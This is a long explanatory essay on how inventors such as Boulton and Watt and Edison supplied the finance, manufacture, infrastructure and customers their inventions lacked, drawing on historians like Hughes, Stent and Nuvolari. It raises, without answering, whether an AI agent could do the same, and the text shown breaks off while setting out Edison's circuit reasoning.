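# Inventors who built the missing system themselves, and whether an AI could do the same

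## What makes an invention stall, and what is a system-builder?

A sound invention can go unused for years because no workshop can make its parts accurately enough, nobody sells the fuel it needs, or potential buyers see no reason to change their habits. James Watt's improved steam engine went unused for about a decade, and Thomas Edison's electric lamp would have had little use outside the laboratory without generators and cables to power it. Both inventors and their partners supplied what was missing themselves. Historians of technology call people who do this system-builders. An inventor can also sell or license the design and leave the rest to other firms, or wait until someone else supplies what is missing.

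### Complements and absorption limits

A complement is anything an invention needs in order to be useful that is not part of the invention. A shipping container, for example, is a steel box of a standard size that a decent metalworks could build, but on its own it saves little money. The saving comes when a crane lifts the box, still packed, from a ship onto a lorry. That requires ships shaped to hold containers, ports with the right cranes, and enough exporters who pack their goods that way. The economist David Teece notes in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* that lorries were the easy part, since a haulier can convert one to other freight at low cost. The ships and terminals were harder, because they and the container depended on each other.

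Teece uses the term "complementary assets" mostly for things a firm can own or hire, such as factories, sales staff and repair shops. He thinks almost every innovation needs some of them, even a part that plugs straight into an existing machine. The wider notion of a complement also includes things no firm owns, such as a law that permits the invention or a public that knows how to use it.

An economy reaches an absorption limit when it cannot use a new idea because it lacks the complements the idea needs. A country without container terminals has reached this limit for shipping containers, and improving the container will not help. A body of knowledge can also have an absorption limit, when someone makes a true finding before the facts needed to build on it are known.

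Complements often need complements of their own. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, by the historian of technology Thomas Hughes (1991), retells Lynn White's account of the heavy plough, which peasants adopted when they moved from the dry soils of the Mediterranean to the wet river valleys of northern Europe. The new plough took eight oxen to pull, and few peasants owned eight. So villagers pooled their animals, merged their holdings into large open fields and let a village council decide when to plant and plough. Later the horse began to displace the ox, but only once farmers had a new harness, a nailed horseshoe and a crop rotation that yielded oats for feed. Hughes faults White for treating technology as the driver of social change. White's account still shows that complements can develop over generations without a system-builder, since no founder or firm was at the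 centre of these changes.

### Four kinds of missing input

An invention can stall because it lacks knowledge or evidence, tools, production capacity, or users willing to adopt it. These categories are rough, but they are useful because money and good organisation can supply some of the missing things far more easily than others.

Production capacity is the easiest missing piece to supply. Once someone knows how to make the product, a firm can build factories, buy raw materials and train workers. *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of Hughes's *American Genesis*, describes how Henry Ford's car business between the world wars included blast furnaces, mines and railways as well as assembly lines.

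Tools are the machines and instruments needed to make even one good specimen. Money can fix a lack of tools if some toolmaker already has the method or is close to it. If no one is close, the missing piece is knowledge, and a larger budget pays for more attempts but doesn't guarantee a result.

Users are a mixed case. A company can win them by cutting its price, lending them the money to buy or teaching them the skill. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity supply, kept lowering his rates to sell more current, and he liked to show charts contrasting Chicago with London, where electricity was expensive and output was low. But price was only part of London's trouble. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, a summary of Hughes's 1983 book *Networks of Power*, describes how London ended up with many small power stations while Chicago and Berlin each had a few large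 ones. Hughes attributed the difference to factors such as the boundaries of local authorities and the interests of large potential customers, and he thought London's industry suffered as a result. A rich firm can lobby to remove a borough boundary, but it can't be sure of succeeding.

Knowledge is the least certain of the four. Research money helps when people already agree on the question, and it can pay for evidence, such as a trial that shows doctors whether a new drug is safe. But it cannot determine the trial's result, and a treatment whose benefit appears after ten years takes about ten years to test. Money helps even less when an idea depends on a theory that nobody has thought of yet, because a patron has no specific work to commission.

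### Discoveries that nobody can build on

In 1972 the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent named that worst case in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*. He called a discovery premature if no chain of simple inferences links its implications to what scientists already accept. His main example is Oswald Avery's 1944 demonstration that DNA is the genetic material in bacteria. Geneticists read and discussed Avery's paper but could do little with it. At a 1950 symposium for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics, only one of twenty essayists gave it more than a passing mention.

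The obstacle was that most biologists believed DNA was a chain of the same four units repeating in a fixed order, and a molecule that is always the same cannot carry information. Erwin Chargaff then found that the proportions of the four units vary between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase showed that a virus infecting a bacterium sends at least 80 per cent of its DNA inside and leaves at least 80 per cent of its protein outside. Within a few months biologists were speculating about a genetic code.

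Chargaff, Hershey and Chase did the kind of laboratory work that a funder could have paid for earlier, so more money would arguably have shortened Avery's eight years. That argument is weaker in Michael Polanyi's case. Between 1914 and 1916 he published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, with strong experimental support. The leading authorities thought it ridiculous because it clashed with the electrical picture of matter that physicists had just adopted. His results made sense only in the 1930s, when quantum mechanics, which no patron could have commissioned in 1916, provided a new account of molecular forces.

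Stent also believed that scientists can recognise premature claims in their own day. In his example, some experimental psychologists had reported about ten years earlier that they could transfer a memory by injecting an untrained animal with an extract from a trained one. Few neurophysiologists bothered to check, because the result didn't fit anything they knew about the brain, and those who tried found the experiments difficult to repeat. The example should worry anyone who wants to fund neglected ideas, because a true but premature finding and a false one look much alike at the time. According to UC Press, the publisher of *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a later volume on the subject, Stent thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore premature claims. Some other writers on discovery hold that scientists can identify a premature claim only in hindsight.

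Most absorption limits involve no puzzle of this sort. Everyone in a port without cranes understands what a container is for.

An absorption limit is different from "absorptive capacity", which Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define as a firm's ability to see the value of outside information, take it in and use it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what people in the firm already know, from basic skills and a shared language to the latest research in the field. (Economists had earlier applied the phrase to whole nations and the outside resources they could take up, which is nearer to an absorption limit.) Their term describes a trait of one firm, whereas an absorption limit is a condition of the world around it. A shipping line full of container experts has plenty of absorptive capacity, but it still can't run a container service if no port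 on its route has a crane.

### Reverse salients and system-builders

Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a component that lags behind and holds back the whole system. The term comes from the military, where it describes a stretch of an advancing front line that bulges backward.

His example in the 1991 essay is the ship's compass. From the mid-nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and brought electric motors and lights aboard. These improvements filled the ship with magnetic fields that disturbed its magnetic compass. Better guns made the fault more serious, because a small error in heading causes a wider miss at longer range. The American inventor Elmer Sperry and several rivals saw the problem, and an arms race provided money for research. By the eve of the First World War they had introduced the gyrocompass, which works from the earth's rotation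 and is unaffected by stray magnetism. Money helped to close this gap in knowledge because everyone could see what was wrong.

Inventors can use a reverse salient to decide where to work, since improving other parts of a system achieves little until the lagging part catches up. That part can be something other than a machine. In *High variability discourse in the history and sociology of large technical systems*, Joerges (1999) quotes Hughes's 1987 list of what a technological system contains: turbines and transmission lines, but also manufacturing firms, utility companies, investment banks, university research, regulatory laws and coal mines. On that view, a bank that refuses to lend can hold back a power system just as a bad generator can.

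Sperry learned early in his career that established manufacturers were seldom willing to abandon a product line, with the skill and capital already invested in it, for an unrelated new device. So many times he had to create both the device and the organisation that would make and sell it. Hughes, who went through Sperry's papers for a biography, found that Sperry drew no distinction between technical, economic and institutional problems.

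A system-builder is a person or firm that designs an invention together with its complements and organises the supply of both. Edison described the design half as making many devices, "each adapted for use with every other", in a passage that Political Capitalism's *Edison to Enron* takes from Hughes. In a 1987 essay, excerpted in Fandom's notes on *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*, Hughes described the organising half as an ability "to construct or to force unity from diversity".

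Hughes applied the term "system-builder" widely. Many of the system-builders in *The System Must Be First* had trained as engineers, managers or financiers. They include Frederick Taylor, who timed factory workers with a stopwatch and reorganised the whole workplace around the results. The cases that matter for stalled inventions are the narrower ones in which the builder starts with a particular invention and puts together whatever it lacks.

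Two cautions apply to the idea of a system-builder. Joerges complains that researchers often equate a technical system with the large company that operates it, and so overlook users and everyone else outside the company's control. Works in Progress' *Magical systems thinking* (2025) objects to the notion of a master plan. Its example is the first electric grid, which powered a handful of lamps from a water wheel in the English town of Godalming in 1881. It took thousands of people decades of tinkering to get from there to today's grids, and no single genius planned the result. Both points are fair, and they count against the idea that one person can foresee everything. They do less to weaken the claim that a builder can assemble a small but complete first version, which a stalled invention needs before anyone can improve on it.

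The things a system-builder supplies fall under four heads, which serve as a checklist for any particular case:

- Finance: the capital to build before any revenue comes in, and sometimes credit for the customers as well.
- Manufacture: the plant, tools, materials and labour to make the invention and its parts.
- Infrastructure: the networks the invention runs on or travels through, such as power lines, railways or port terminals, along with the legal permission to build them.
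- Marketing: finding customers, setting a price they will pay, and teaching and serving them afterwards.

Ford's business covered all four. Sperry often had to arrange manufacture and marketing, but the gyrocompass needed no new infrastructure because the ships were already at sea. Few inventions lack everything, and how much already exists largely determines whether a builder can afford the attempt. The checklist leaves out knowledge. A builder can pay for research, but the answer has to be within reach of what people already know.

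We can apply the same checklist to artificial intelligence. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, payments, browsers and code. If an AI made sound inventions and society was slow to adopt them, could it act as its own system-builder by working as an agent to raise the money, arrange the manufacturing and infrastructure, and find the customers?

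## What held up Watt's engine, and what did Boulton supply?

James Watt had the idea for his steam engine in May 1765, but the first engines he sold did not start work until 1776. In the meantime he lacked accurate cylinders, skilled workmen, money and, towards the end, enough time left on his patent to make a business worthwhile. Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer of buttons, silver plate and other metal goods, became his partner and found much of what was missing. This used up a large part of Boulton's fortune, and the firm nearly failed before the engine made money.

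### How the engine saved coal

Thomas Newcomen's engine, which mines had used since about 1712 to pump out water, wasted heat on every stroke. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The jet also cooled the cylinder, which the next charge of steam had to reheat before it could do any useful work.

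Watt, who made scientific instruments at the University of Glasgow, found this fault while repairing a small model of the engine. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) describes how Watt first tried modest remedies, such as a wooden cylinder and a carefully measured jet of water. If he kept the cylinder hot, some of the injected water boiled, because water boils at a lower temperature in a vacuum, and the new steam reduced the engine's power. If he cooled the cylinder properly, he wasted coal. He solved the problem by condensing the steam in a second vessel, the condenser, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot.

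Engineers measured an engine's fuel efficiency by its "duty", the pounds of water it could lift by one foot on a bushel of coal. In 1772 John Smeaton, the most respected engineer of the day, got a duty of 9.45 million from an improved Newcomen engine. Watt's first pumping engines reached about 18 million and his later ones 26 million, according to *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001).

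| Engine | Duty (millions) | Coal needed for the same work (average engine of 1769 = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average Newcomen engine, 1769 | 5.6 | 100 |
| Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1772 | 9.45 | 59 |
| Watt's engine, early | 18 | 31 |
| Watt's engine, established design | 26 | 22 |

Watt also closed the top of the cylinder and used steam instead of air to push the piston down. Newcomen's cylinder had been open at the top, so builders could seal the gap around the piston with a layer of water. In Watt's engine, that water would have evaporated and carried off heat, so the piston itself had to fit tightly. This required a more accurately bored cylinder than ironworks were used to making.

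### Roebuck's failure and Wilkinson's cylinders

Watt's first backer was John Roebuck, who paid for the work with money from his coal mines and potteries. Watt built a trial engine at Kinneil in Scotland, and in January 1769 he took out a fourteen-year patent. The engine never ran well. The Carron ironworks had bored its cylinder on one of Smeaton's machines, which wasn't accurate enough. Watt also complained of "villainous bad workmen" who couldn't make a working model.

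Boulton wanted a better engine because water wheels drove his Soho factory and the stream ran low in summer. Birmingham City Council's *Steam engines* quotes a letter of February 1766 in which he told Benjamin Franklin that the coming dry season would force him back to work on a "fire engine" of his own. His experiments achieved little, but because of them he understood what Watt was describing when the two men met in 1768.

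The next year Boulton was invited to join Roebuck and Watt, on terms that would have let him make engines for three counties. He declined in a letter that set out his own plan, which the Victorian biographer Smiles printed in *Lives of Boulton and Watt*. Boulton thought the engine would need "money, very accurate workmanship, and extensive correspondence", which covers finance, manufacture and marketing. He wanted to build a factory beside his own canal, train workmen there and supply "engines for all the world". The factory would use tools too expensive for anyone building a single engine, and he expected them to cut the cost by 20 per cent and make the work far more accurate.

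Boulton could take over Roebuck's share of the engine only once Roebuck failed. By 1773 Roebuck owed money to both Boulton and John Fothergill, Boulton's partner in the hardware business, and he went bankrupt. The Hopkin Thomas Project's *Capital and Labour*, a history that draws on the firm's letters, puts the cost of the share to Boulton at £2,200. Watt moved to Birmingham in May 1774. Boulton's men reassembled the Kinneil engine at Soho, and by November Watt could report that it worked better than any other engine yet made. Smiles credits the skill of the Soho workmen.

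The engine also got a new cylinder from John Wilkinson, an ironmaster who had patented a better way of boring cannon in 1774. His machine turned the casting while the boring rod stayed still, which made the hole much more accurate. Watt had needed such a tool in 1765, when none existed, but he had no part in developing this one. For a while nobody else could match it. In February 1776 Boulton promised that his firm would be a good customer of Carron if Carron could bore cylinders as finely as Wilkinson did.

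The economist F. M. Scherer, in a 1965 study that Nuvolari quotes, concluded that Watt's engine would have had at least moderate success without Wilkinson, though less than it did. He thought historians went too far in calling Wilkinson's machine vital, as they often do, since a few Watt engines ran without Wilkinson cylinders. Watt could also have kept the old water seal and settled for the coal that the condenser alone would save. An inventor who insists on the best version of his machine may need complements that a cruder version would not.

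### Parliament's extension of the patent

By the end of 1774, six of the patent's fourteen years had gone. Boulton would not pay for workshops and tools if rivals were free to copy the engine just as it began to sell. Copying had already started, because one of Watt's workmen at Carron had stolen drawings of the Kinneil engine and sold them. In February 1775 Watt petitioned Parliament for more time. He argued in a printed paper for members that the engine could not make a profit without a further large outlay, and that people took up new inventions so slowly that his patent might run out first. He had also been offered a post in Russia at about £1,000 a year, and he put off his answer until he knew whether the bill had passed.

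Mine owners objected because they wanted free use of the engine as early as possible, but Parliament passed the Act in May 1775, extending the patent to 1800.

Johnson (2016), in *The Myth of Mr Burke and Mr Watt*, found no evidence in the records that the statesman Edmund Burke spoke on the bill, and no recorded vote, though many histories say he denounced the monopoly in a great speech and then lost the vote. Burke did oppose the bill, probably for the sake of mine owners in Bristol, which he represented. But in the same session he supported a friend's request to extend a patent on porcelain, so he can't have objected to such extensions in principle. Johnson also mentions a rejected amendment for a sort of compulsory licence, which generally obliges a patent holder to let others use an invention for a fee. Watt and Boulton therefore kept the right to refuse licences, which they later did.

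After the Act passed, the two men became partners. Their first engines for customers started work in 1776. They blew air into Wilkinson's furnaces at Broseley, pumped water out of the Bloomfield colliery in Staffordshire, and served a distillery at Stratford-le-Bow near London.

### Where the money came from

Under the partnership, Boulton paid for all experiments and patents and provided the trading stock, in return for two thirds of the profits. Watt received £330 a year until the business could support him.

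Boulton began with his own property. His wife had brought him £28,000, and he sold an estate for £15,000 and sold or mortgaged much of what his father had left him. He also drew on the hardware firm of Boulton & Fothergill, although Fothergill had refused to have anything to do with engines. In 1780 the firm's cashier estimated that it had lost £11,000 in eighteen years on a capital of £20,000. Boulton's friends also lent him money, including the author Thomas Day, who lent £3,000 at 4 per cent, Wilkinson, and the potter Josiah Wedgwood. They received fixed interest and no share in the business.

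By the summer of 1778 this was not enough. Boulton owed large sums to the London bank of Lowe, Vere, Williams & Jennings, and in July its junior partner fled to France after accepting £180,000 of bills that he had kept out of the books. Boulton wrote that the bank might survive if the West Indian merchant fleet got home safely past the French navy, because many of the bank's securities depended on the cargoes. The bank pressed him to repay just when he needed to borrow more. Watt tried the bankers of Cornwall, where the firm was putting up its first mine engines, and reported that nobody he had talked to would lend even £500 on the security of the scheme. That same month a fire at Soho did £3,000 to £4,000 of damage, and insurance covered only part of it.

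According to the Hopkin Thomas Project, Boulton got through the month by collecting £1,000 from Moscow for hardware, £1,000 towards an order of plate and £1,000 from his shares in a canal company, and by persuading the bank to wait. The engine business survived because he had other businesses, even though the largest of them was losing money.

Towards the end of 1778 Boulton arranged to borrow £7,000 from a merchant named Wiss. In exchange Wiss would receive an annuity, guaranteed by the payments due from engine customers. The loan would let Boulton spend future royalties early. Wiss wanted particular engines assigned to him by name, and he wanted their owners to pay him directly. The partners resisted direct payment because it would have undermined their authority over their customers.

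Lenders also wanted a hold on Watt. If an engine stopped, the payments on it stopped too, and only he could be relied on to fix it. The bank therefore insisted, with good reason, that he sign personal bonds for the debt. He spent years begging Boulton to get him released. As Watt saw it, he had agreed to bring the invention and Boulton the capital.

The worst time came in the winter of 1781 and the following spring. The firm could not pay its Christmas bills or its workmen without help from Boulton & Fothergill, and new orders almost stopped. Its net income from the engines erected up to the end of 1782 was £3,724, but would have been £9,878 if all of them had been running. The firm's position then eased, as Fothergill's death in 1782 simplified the accounts and payments from Cornwall let Boulton cut the bank debt by £10,000 in 1783. Watt stopped drawing his £330 in 1785, and in 1787, twenty-two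 years after he had the idea, the firm credited him with £4,000.

### What Soho made and what it bought

In 1769 Boulton planned to build whole engines under one roof, but the firm he and Watt set up in 1775 could not afford to. It supplied drawings, sent a man to supervise the assembly of each engine, and made at Soho only the parts that needed special care, such as valves. Customers could buy the boiler and other heavy parts wherever they liked, but the partners insisted that the cylinder come from Wilkinson. This spared them the cost of an iron foundry but left them dependent on one supplier for the part that was hardest to make. In 1776 Boulton asked Wilkinson to cast and bore a dozen cylinders, from 12 to 50 inches across, so that Soho could produce an engine within two or three weeks of an order.

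Skilled labour was harder to get than iron. Soho had no slide lathes or planing machines, so accuracy depended on each man's hand and eye. As orders grew, the firm had to hire ordinary mechanics who had little experience of metalwork and, by Smiles's account, drank heavily. Boulton and Watt dealt with this by keeping each man on one narrow class of work until he was expert. Trained men were then hard to keep, because agents from France, Russia and the German states offered higher wages to anyone who knew how to build the engine. Two fitters sent to London to erect the distillery engine came under strong pressure to leave for Russia.

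The works grew as money allowed. Boulton built a forge at the start and an engine shop in 1781. The partners didn't open the Soho Foundry, where they could cast and bore cylinders themselves and make a complete engine, until the mid-1790s, when their patent had only a few years left. For most of the patent's term, they designed engines and organised the work but relied on other people's factories.

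### One third of the coal saved

The customer paid for an engine's materials and for the labour of erecting it, at ordinary prices. The Bloomfield engine cost the colliery £2,000. The partners took no profit on the parts they supplied. Their income came from a yearly payment, which they worked out as follows:

Yearly payment = ⅓ × (cost of the coal a common engine would have burned for the same work − cost of the coal the Watt engine burned)

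Suppose a mine's Newcomen engine burns £600 of coal a year, and a Watt engine does the same work on £300. The mine pays Boulton & Watt a third of the saving, £100 a year, and keeps £200. If it spent £2,000 to replace a working engine, it would need ten years to recover the money. A mine that had to buy an engine anyway would come out ahead sooner.

The payment varied with the local price of coal. On a coalfield, coal was so cheap that saving it was worth little. Cornwall's copper and tin mines had to bring coal in by sea from Wales, so the payments there were large. In 1780 the Wheal Virgin mine agreed to pay £2,500 a year, which, at one third of the savings, would correspond to £7,500 of coal saved. From 1777 to 1782 Cornwall provided more than 40 per cent of the firm's business, according to the historian Jennifer Tann, whom Nuvolari quotes.

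The Hopkin Thomas Project attributes the whole arrangement to lack of capital. The partners couldn't afford large works or stocks of iron, so they let customers pay for those things and took their own payment later. This reduced the money Boulton had to put up at the start but delayed the returns. Lack of money can't be the only reason, though, because Watt had hinted at a charge on savings as early as 1769, before the firm existed. Such a charge also suited doubtful buyers, who would owe little if the engine failed to save coal.

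The scheme caused constant quarrels. Nobody could easily measure how much coal an engine had burned or how much water it had lifted, and Watt even designed a tamper-proof counter to record its strokes. Comparing the engine with a common one was harder still, because the common engine was hypothetical. If a Watt engine with a duty of 18 million burned £300 of coal, its owner would owe about £90 a year if the partners compared it with Smeaton's improved engine, but about £222 if they compared it with the average engine of 1769.

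Nuvolari lists other complaints from mine owners. The payments were highest in winter, when there was most water to pump and the mine produced least. Owners learned what they owed only after the debt had fallen due. They also resented paying rent on a machine they had already bought. Boulton soon argued for a fixed yearly sum instead. Watt was attached to his tables and gave way reluctantly. For the later engines that drove machinery, the firm charged £5 a year per horsepower.

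### Finding customers and keeping them in business

The early engines served as advertisements. Ironmasters near Wilkinson's works put off building Newcomen engines until they could see how his Watt engine performed. Boulton told Watt not to let the engine make a single stroke until he had removed every possible cause of failure. In London, rumours spread among engineers that the new engine didn't work, so the one at the Stratford-le-Bow distillery mattered a good deal. Smeaton went to see it and judged it pretty but too complicated for practical use. As he left, he gave the man in charge money for drink. The man drank so much that the next day he let the engine run out of control and broke its valves, and the firm had to repair it.

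Boulton tried a much larger demonstration once Watt had designed an engine that could turn a wheel as well as work a pump. Orders for these rotative engines were slow at first. In 1783 Boulton proposed a steam-powered flour mill in London, the Albion Mill, to show manufacturers what the engine could do. London investors were unwilling, so he and Watt provided most of the capital, including £6,000 from Boulton. Millers opposed the company's application for a charter, arguing that steam would take work from wind and water mills, and the government refused to grant one. The owners went ahead as an ordinary partnership and started the mill in 1786. Smiles describes many faults in its first months and many letters from Watt about how to find them.

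Boulton also put money into Cornish mines, because some ran out of it before the engine had finished pumping out the water, and a closed mine paid nothing. In 1780 the agent for one of them, Wheal Union, said its owners would give it up unless new investors came forward, and the partners took a sixteenth share. By the end of that year Boulton was involved in five mines. In 1782 he and his friends took a quarter of a mine that nobody had worked for twenty-five years. Each purchase protected the income from an engine but drained cash from a firm that had very little.

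Boulton began by selling pumps but came to arrange the market for his customers' copper as well, because even a drained mine could fail if copper was cheap. In 1780 he expected steam pumping to double the country's output of ore within eighteen months. By 1785 the copper trade was in deep trouble, which Smiles blames on wasteful working and competition among many small companies. Boulton helped set up a company that agreed to buy all the ore of the principal mines for eleven years at a price that would keep them in business. He brought in friends as shareholders and found a buyer in the Dutch mint. Still, when one group of mines announced a wage cut, several hundred miners marched on Truro, the Cornish town where the company had its offices, and threatened to pull down every engine he had put up in the county.

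### What the partners found ready-made

Boulton and Watt's engine needed almost no new infrastructure. Mines already had shafts, pumps and a way of getting coal, and Boulton's factory already stood beside a canal.

There was also demand for the engine. British builders had put up more than 500 steam engines before 1775, so mine owners knew what a steam engine was for and had men who could look after one. Boulton and Watt had to persuade them that their engine was better, which is much easier than explaining what an engine does. In 1771 a friend wrote to Watt that four or five Cornish copper mines were about to close because coal cost too much, and that a Derbyshire mining company would have to abandon its mine unless Watt could help.

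Cornwall also had an unusual rule that let an investor in a mine withdraw and lose only what he had put in. In an ordinary partnership at that time, each partner was liable for the firm's debts with everything he owned. Without the Cornish rule, Boulton could hardly have risked taking shares in so many mines while deep in debt.

Boulton and Watt depended on others for both Wilkinson's boring machine and the Act of 1775, which extended Watt's patent. Boulton's friends in Parliament helped to get the Act passed, but only Parliament could grant the extension.

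Watt and Boulton built the system together, and neither could have done the other's part. Watt designed the engine, made the drawings and wrote the instructions for erecting it. He hated business and more than once wished he could leave it. Boulton raised the money, hired and organised the workmen, dealt with Parliament and courted customers. In December 1780 Boulton told Fothergill that he would have to leave either Cornwall or Soho, because Watt had neither the health nor the spirits to handle the arguments with mine owners.

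The economist Alfred Marshall observed that when an inventor joins a capitalist, the capitalist usually gets the better deal. But in Watt and Boulton's partnership, Boulton carried nearly all the financial risk. Boulton wanted to reward Fothergill, his partner in a hardware firm, for the money the firm had lent, but Watt did not see why Fothergill should profit from his invention.

### How much of the market they controlled

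The partners never controlled steam power as a whole. The historians John Kanefsky and John Robey compiled a list of every steam engine known to have been built in Britain in the eighteenth century. The updated version that Nuvolari uses has 2,279 engines, of which 479, or about 21 per cent, were Watt engines. Tann, working from the firm's own papers, thinks 449 is more accurate. On either figure, the firm built a little over a quarter of the engines dating from 1775 onwards. The list counts some engines twice because their owners moved them, and it misses small ones that left no record.

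Most of the rest were Newcomen engines. They were cheap to build and maintain, and a colliery with coal to spare had little reason to pay for a more efficient machine.

The partners had much tighter control over efficient engines. Watt had worded his 1769 patent as a set of principles rather than a single design, and he later claimed that it covered six inventions, including the use of steam rather than air to push the piston. Jonathan Hornblower built an engine in 1781 that used steam in two cylinders in turn, and Nuvolari describes how Boulton and Watt obstructed Hornblower's attempts to improve it. A rival, James Pickard, had patented the use of a crank to turn an engine's motion into rotation, so Boulton and Watt had to use a pair of gears instead, the sun and planet, which their engineer William Murdoch had devised.

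Some Cornish mine owners hired local engineers to build "pirate" engines and openly challenged the patent. In the 1790s the partners sued the engine builder Edward Bull and then Hornblower, and in 1799 the judges upheld the patent. The patent ran out about a year later, and the victory destroyed what goodwill the partners still had in Cornwall. Orders from the mines stopped completely, and the firm called its agent home.

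Elsewhere, Boulton & Watt did well without patent protection. Many new makers began selling engines on Watt's principle after 1800, but according to an 1847 account by a colliery engineer, Benjamin Thompson, they aimed to make them cheaply and their engines performed worse. Boulton & Watt kept its prices up for many years and sold more engines than before. By then it was mainly selling engines to drive factory machinery, a market where its skill and reputation still counted.

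### Cornwall after the patent

Cornish engines did not improve at once when the patent ended. Mine owners enjoyed being free of the yearly payments and neglected their engines for about a decade. In 1811 a group of mine managers decided to publish a monthly report on the design, working and duty of each engine. Joel Lean, a respected mine manager, was the first to run the report, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which continued until 1904. At about the same time Richard Trevithick put up a high-pressure pumping engine in Cornwall. He took out no patent on it and let anyone copy it.

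William Pole, who wrote a treatise on these engines in 1844, reckoned that since 1821 their average duty had risen from 28 million to over 50 million, and the duty of the best engines from 47 million to more than 100 million. He found it hard to say who had made which improvement, because there had been so many small ones.

Nuvolari presents this as a case of "collective invention", the economist Robert Allen's term for rival firms freely sharing technical information. Mine investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved anywhere in the county. Engineers worked for one mine after another, and publishing good results brought them more work. No theory could yet predict how a new design would perform, so other people's results were valuable. Resentment of Boulton and Watt also played a part. Cornish engineers took out only 14 of the 873 British steam-engine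 patents between 1750 and 1852.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from sharing, because the *Reporter* appeared just as high-pressure steam arrived and copper mining was expanding fast, which gave engineers many new engines to experiment on. But the slow progress in the decade before 1811 shows that ending a monopoly was not enough by itself to spur improvement.

### Did the patent delay steam power?

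The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine use Watt as a leading example in their case against patents. In a text published by Mises Daily, they argue that he stayed ahead of rivals by exploiting the legal system, and they ask whether he set the industrial revolution back "by a decade or two". They conclude, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Steam Engine Time Delay*, that few engines were built during his monopoly and that competitors held back their improvements until it expired.

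George Selgin and John Turner have answered them several times. Their *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006) objects that the argument relies on distorted history. The main dispute concerns high-pressure engines, which came into use only after 1800 and could work without a condenser. Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam* (2010) summarises their legal point that the patent law of the time did not allow anyone to own a general idea, so Watt's rights covered his condenser and left other designs open. Selgin and Turner's *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (2011) adds that engineers avoided high pressure largely because they thought it too dangerous. It even suggests that the patent may have sped up development by giving Trevithick a reason to find a way round it.

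British builders erected about 11 engines a year between 1734 and 1774 and about 67 a year from 1775 to 1800, which is evidence against the claim that few engines were built. But most of these were Newcomen engines, so the increase is weak evidence of whether the patent held back better designs. Like the critics, Nuvolari thinks the patent seriously harmed innovation. Hornblower's case is good evidence for this view, because Hornblower's engine used a condenser and even a narrow reading of the patent would have covered it.

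The two sides also disagree about how the partners behaved. Bottomley's *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?* (2021) uses new archival material to argue that they were reluctant to sue and eventually willing to license. This is hard to reconcile with Nuvolari's account that they refused licences in Cornwall, unless they became willing only after their refusals had already caused harm.

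The firm's finances offer another way to judge the Act of 1775, which extended Watt's patent to 1800. The original patent would have expired in January 1783, just as the business was starting to pay off its debts, so Boulton had good reason to refuse to invest without an extension. But by 1787 the firm was earning Watt thousands of pounds a year, and its monopoly still had thirteen years to run. Some extension was probably needed to get the engine built and sold, but it is much less clear that it had to last so long.

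## How did Edison design, finance and build a complete lighting system?

When Thomas Edison turned to electric lighting in September 1878, nobody sold electricity to homes, and no city had a network of mains to carry it. Boulton and Watt, by contrast, had sold their engine to mines that already had shafts, pumps and a supply of coal. Over the next four years, Edison and his staff designed the lamp, the generators (then called dynamos), the underground mains and the meters, and he and his associates opened factories to make them. On 4 September 1882 his company began lighting part of lower Manhattan from a power station on Pearl Street. The station did not earn a profit until 1884, and by 1892 Edison had lost control of the business.

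### Matching the price and convenience of gas

Edison copied gas lighting because city people already paid for it. A gas company made gas from coal at a central works, piped it under the streets to burners in each room, and charged by meter. *Conceiving the System*, an essay by the Thomas A. Edison Papers project at Rutgers University, describes the plan he gave the *New York Sun* in September 1878. He would drive fifteen or twenty dynamos with a 500-horsepower engine and send the current through underground mains. Inside buildings, the wires would run through the old gas pipes to lamps in converted gas fixtures. Customers would pay by meter.

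A week earlier he had seen the dynamos he had in mind at the workshop of William Wallace, a Connecticut brass founder, who used them for arc lights. An arc light makes a continuous spark between two pieces of carbon. Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light*, which draws on the laboratory's records, puts its brightness at perhaps 4,000 candles, against ten or twenty for a gaslight. Arc lights suited streets and large halls, but domestic lighting made up 90 per cent of the market, according to IEEE-USA InSight. Edison therefore wanted an incandescent lamp, in which a current heats a thin strip or thread, called a filament, until it glows.

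Edison closely studied gas lighting, his competitor. Commonplace describes him walking the streets and filling hundreds of notebook pages with details of how people used and metered gas. In one notebook, which Sciensity (2013) quotes, he wrote that his aim was the "exact imitation of all done by gas". The archive's entry for Edison's *Notebook #190* (1881) dates a related set of notebooks to about January 1881, so he may have written this more than two years after he began working towards that aim.

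Francis Upton, a physicist on Edison's staff, quantified the price target in September 1880. In calculations printed in the Thomas A. Edison Papers, he assumed that a lamp would last 600 hours and replace a gas jet burning five cubic feet an hour. Over the lamp's life, the jet would have used 3,000 cubic feet of gas, costing the customer $4.50 at $1.50 per thousand cubic feet.

| Over a lamp's 600 hours | One lamp | 10,000 lamps |
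| --- | --- | --- |
| Income, if customers pay what gas would cost | $4.50 | $45,000 |
| Cost of power | $1.50 | $15,000 |
| Cost of the lamp | $0.35 | $3,500 |
| Profit | $2.65 | $26,500 |

Upton's list has no separate entry for the mains, the buildings or interest on the money needed to pay for them, so the margin may be less generous than it looks.

### Why the lamp needed a high resistance

Gas customers could turn one burner off and leave the rest alight, and Edison wanted his lamps to work the same way. That ruled out a series circuit, in which the current passes through each lamp in turn, so switching one off puts out all the others. He had to use a parallel circuit, which connects each lamp separately to the two main wires. Those wires must carry the combined current of all the lamps, so the current each lamp draws is very important.

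The reasoning needs only three rules:

- Voltage = current × resistance
- Power used by a lamp = voltage × current
- Power lost as heat in a wire = current² × resistance of the wire

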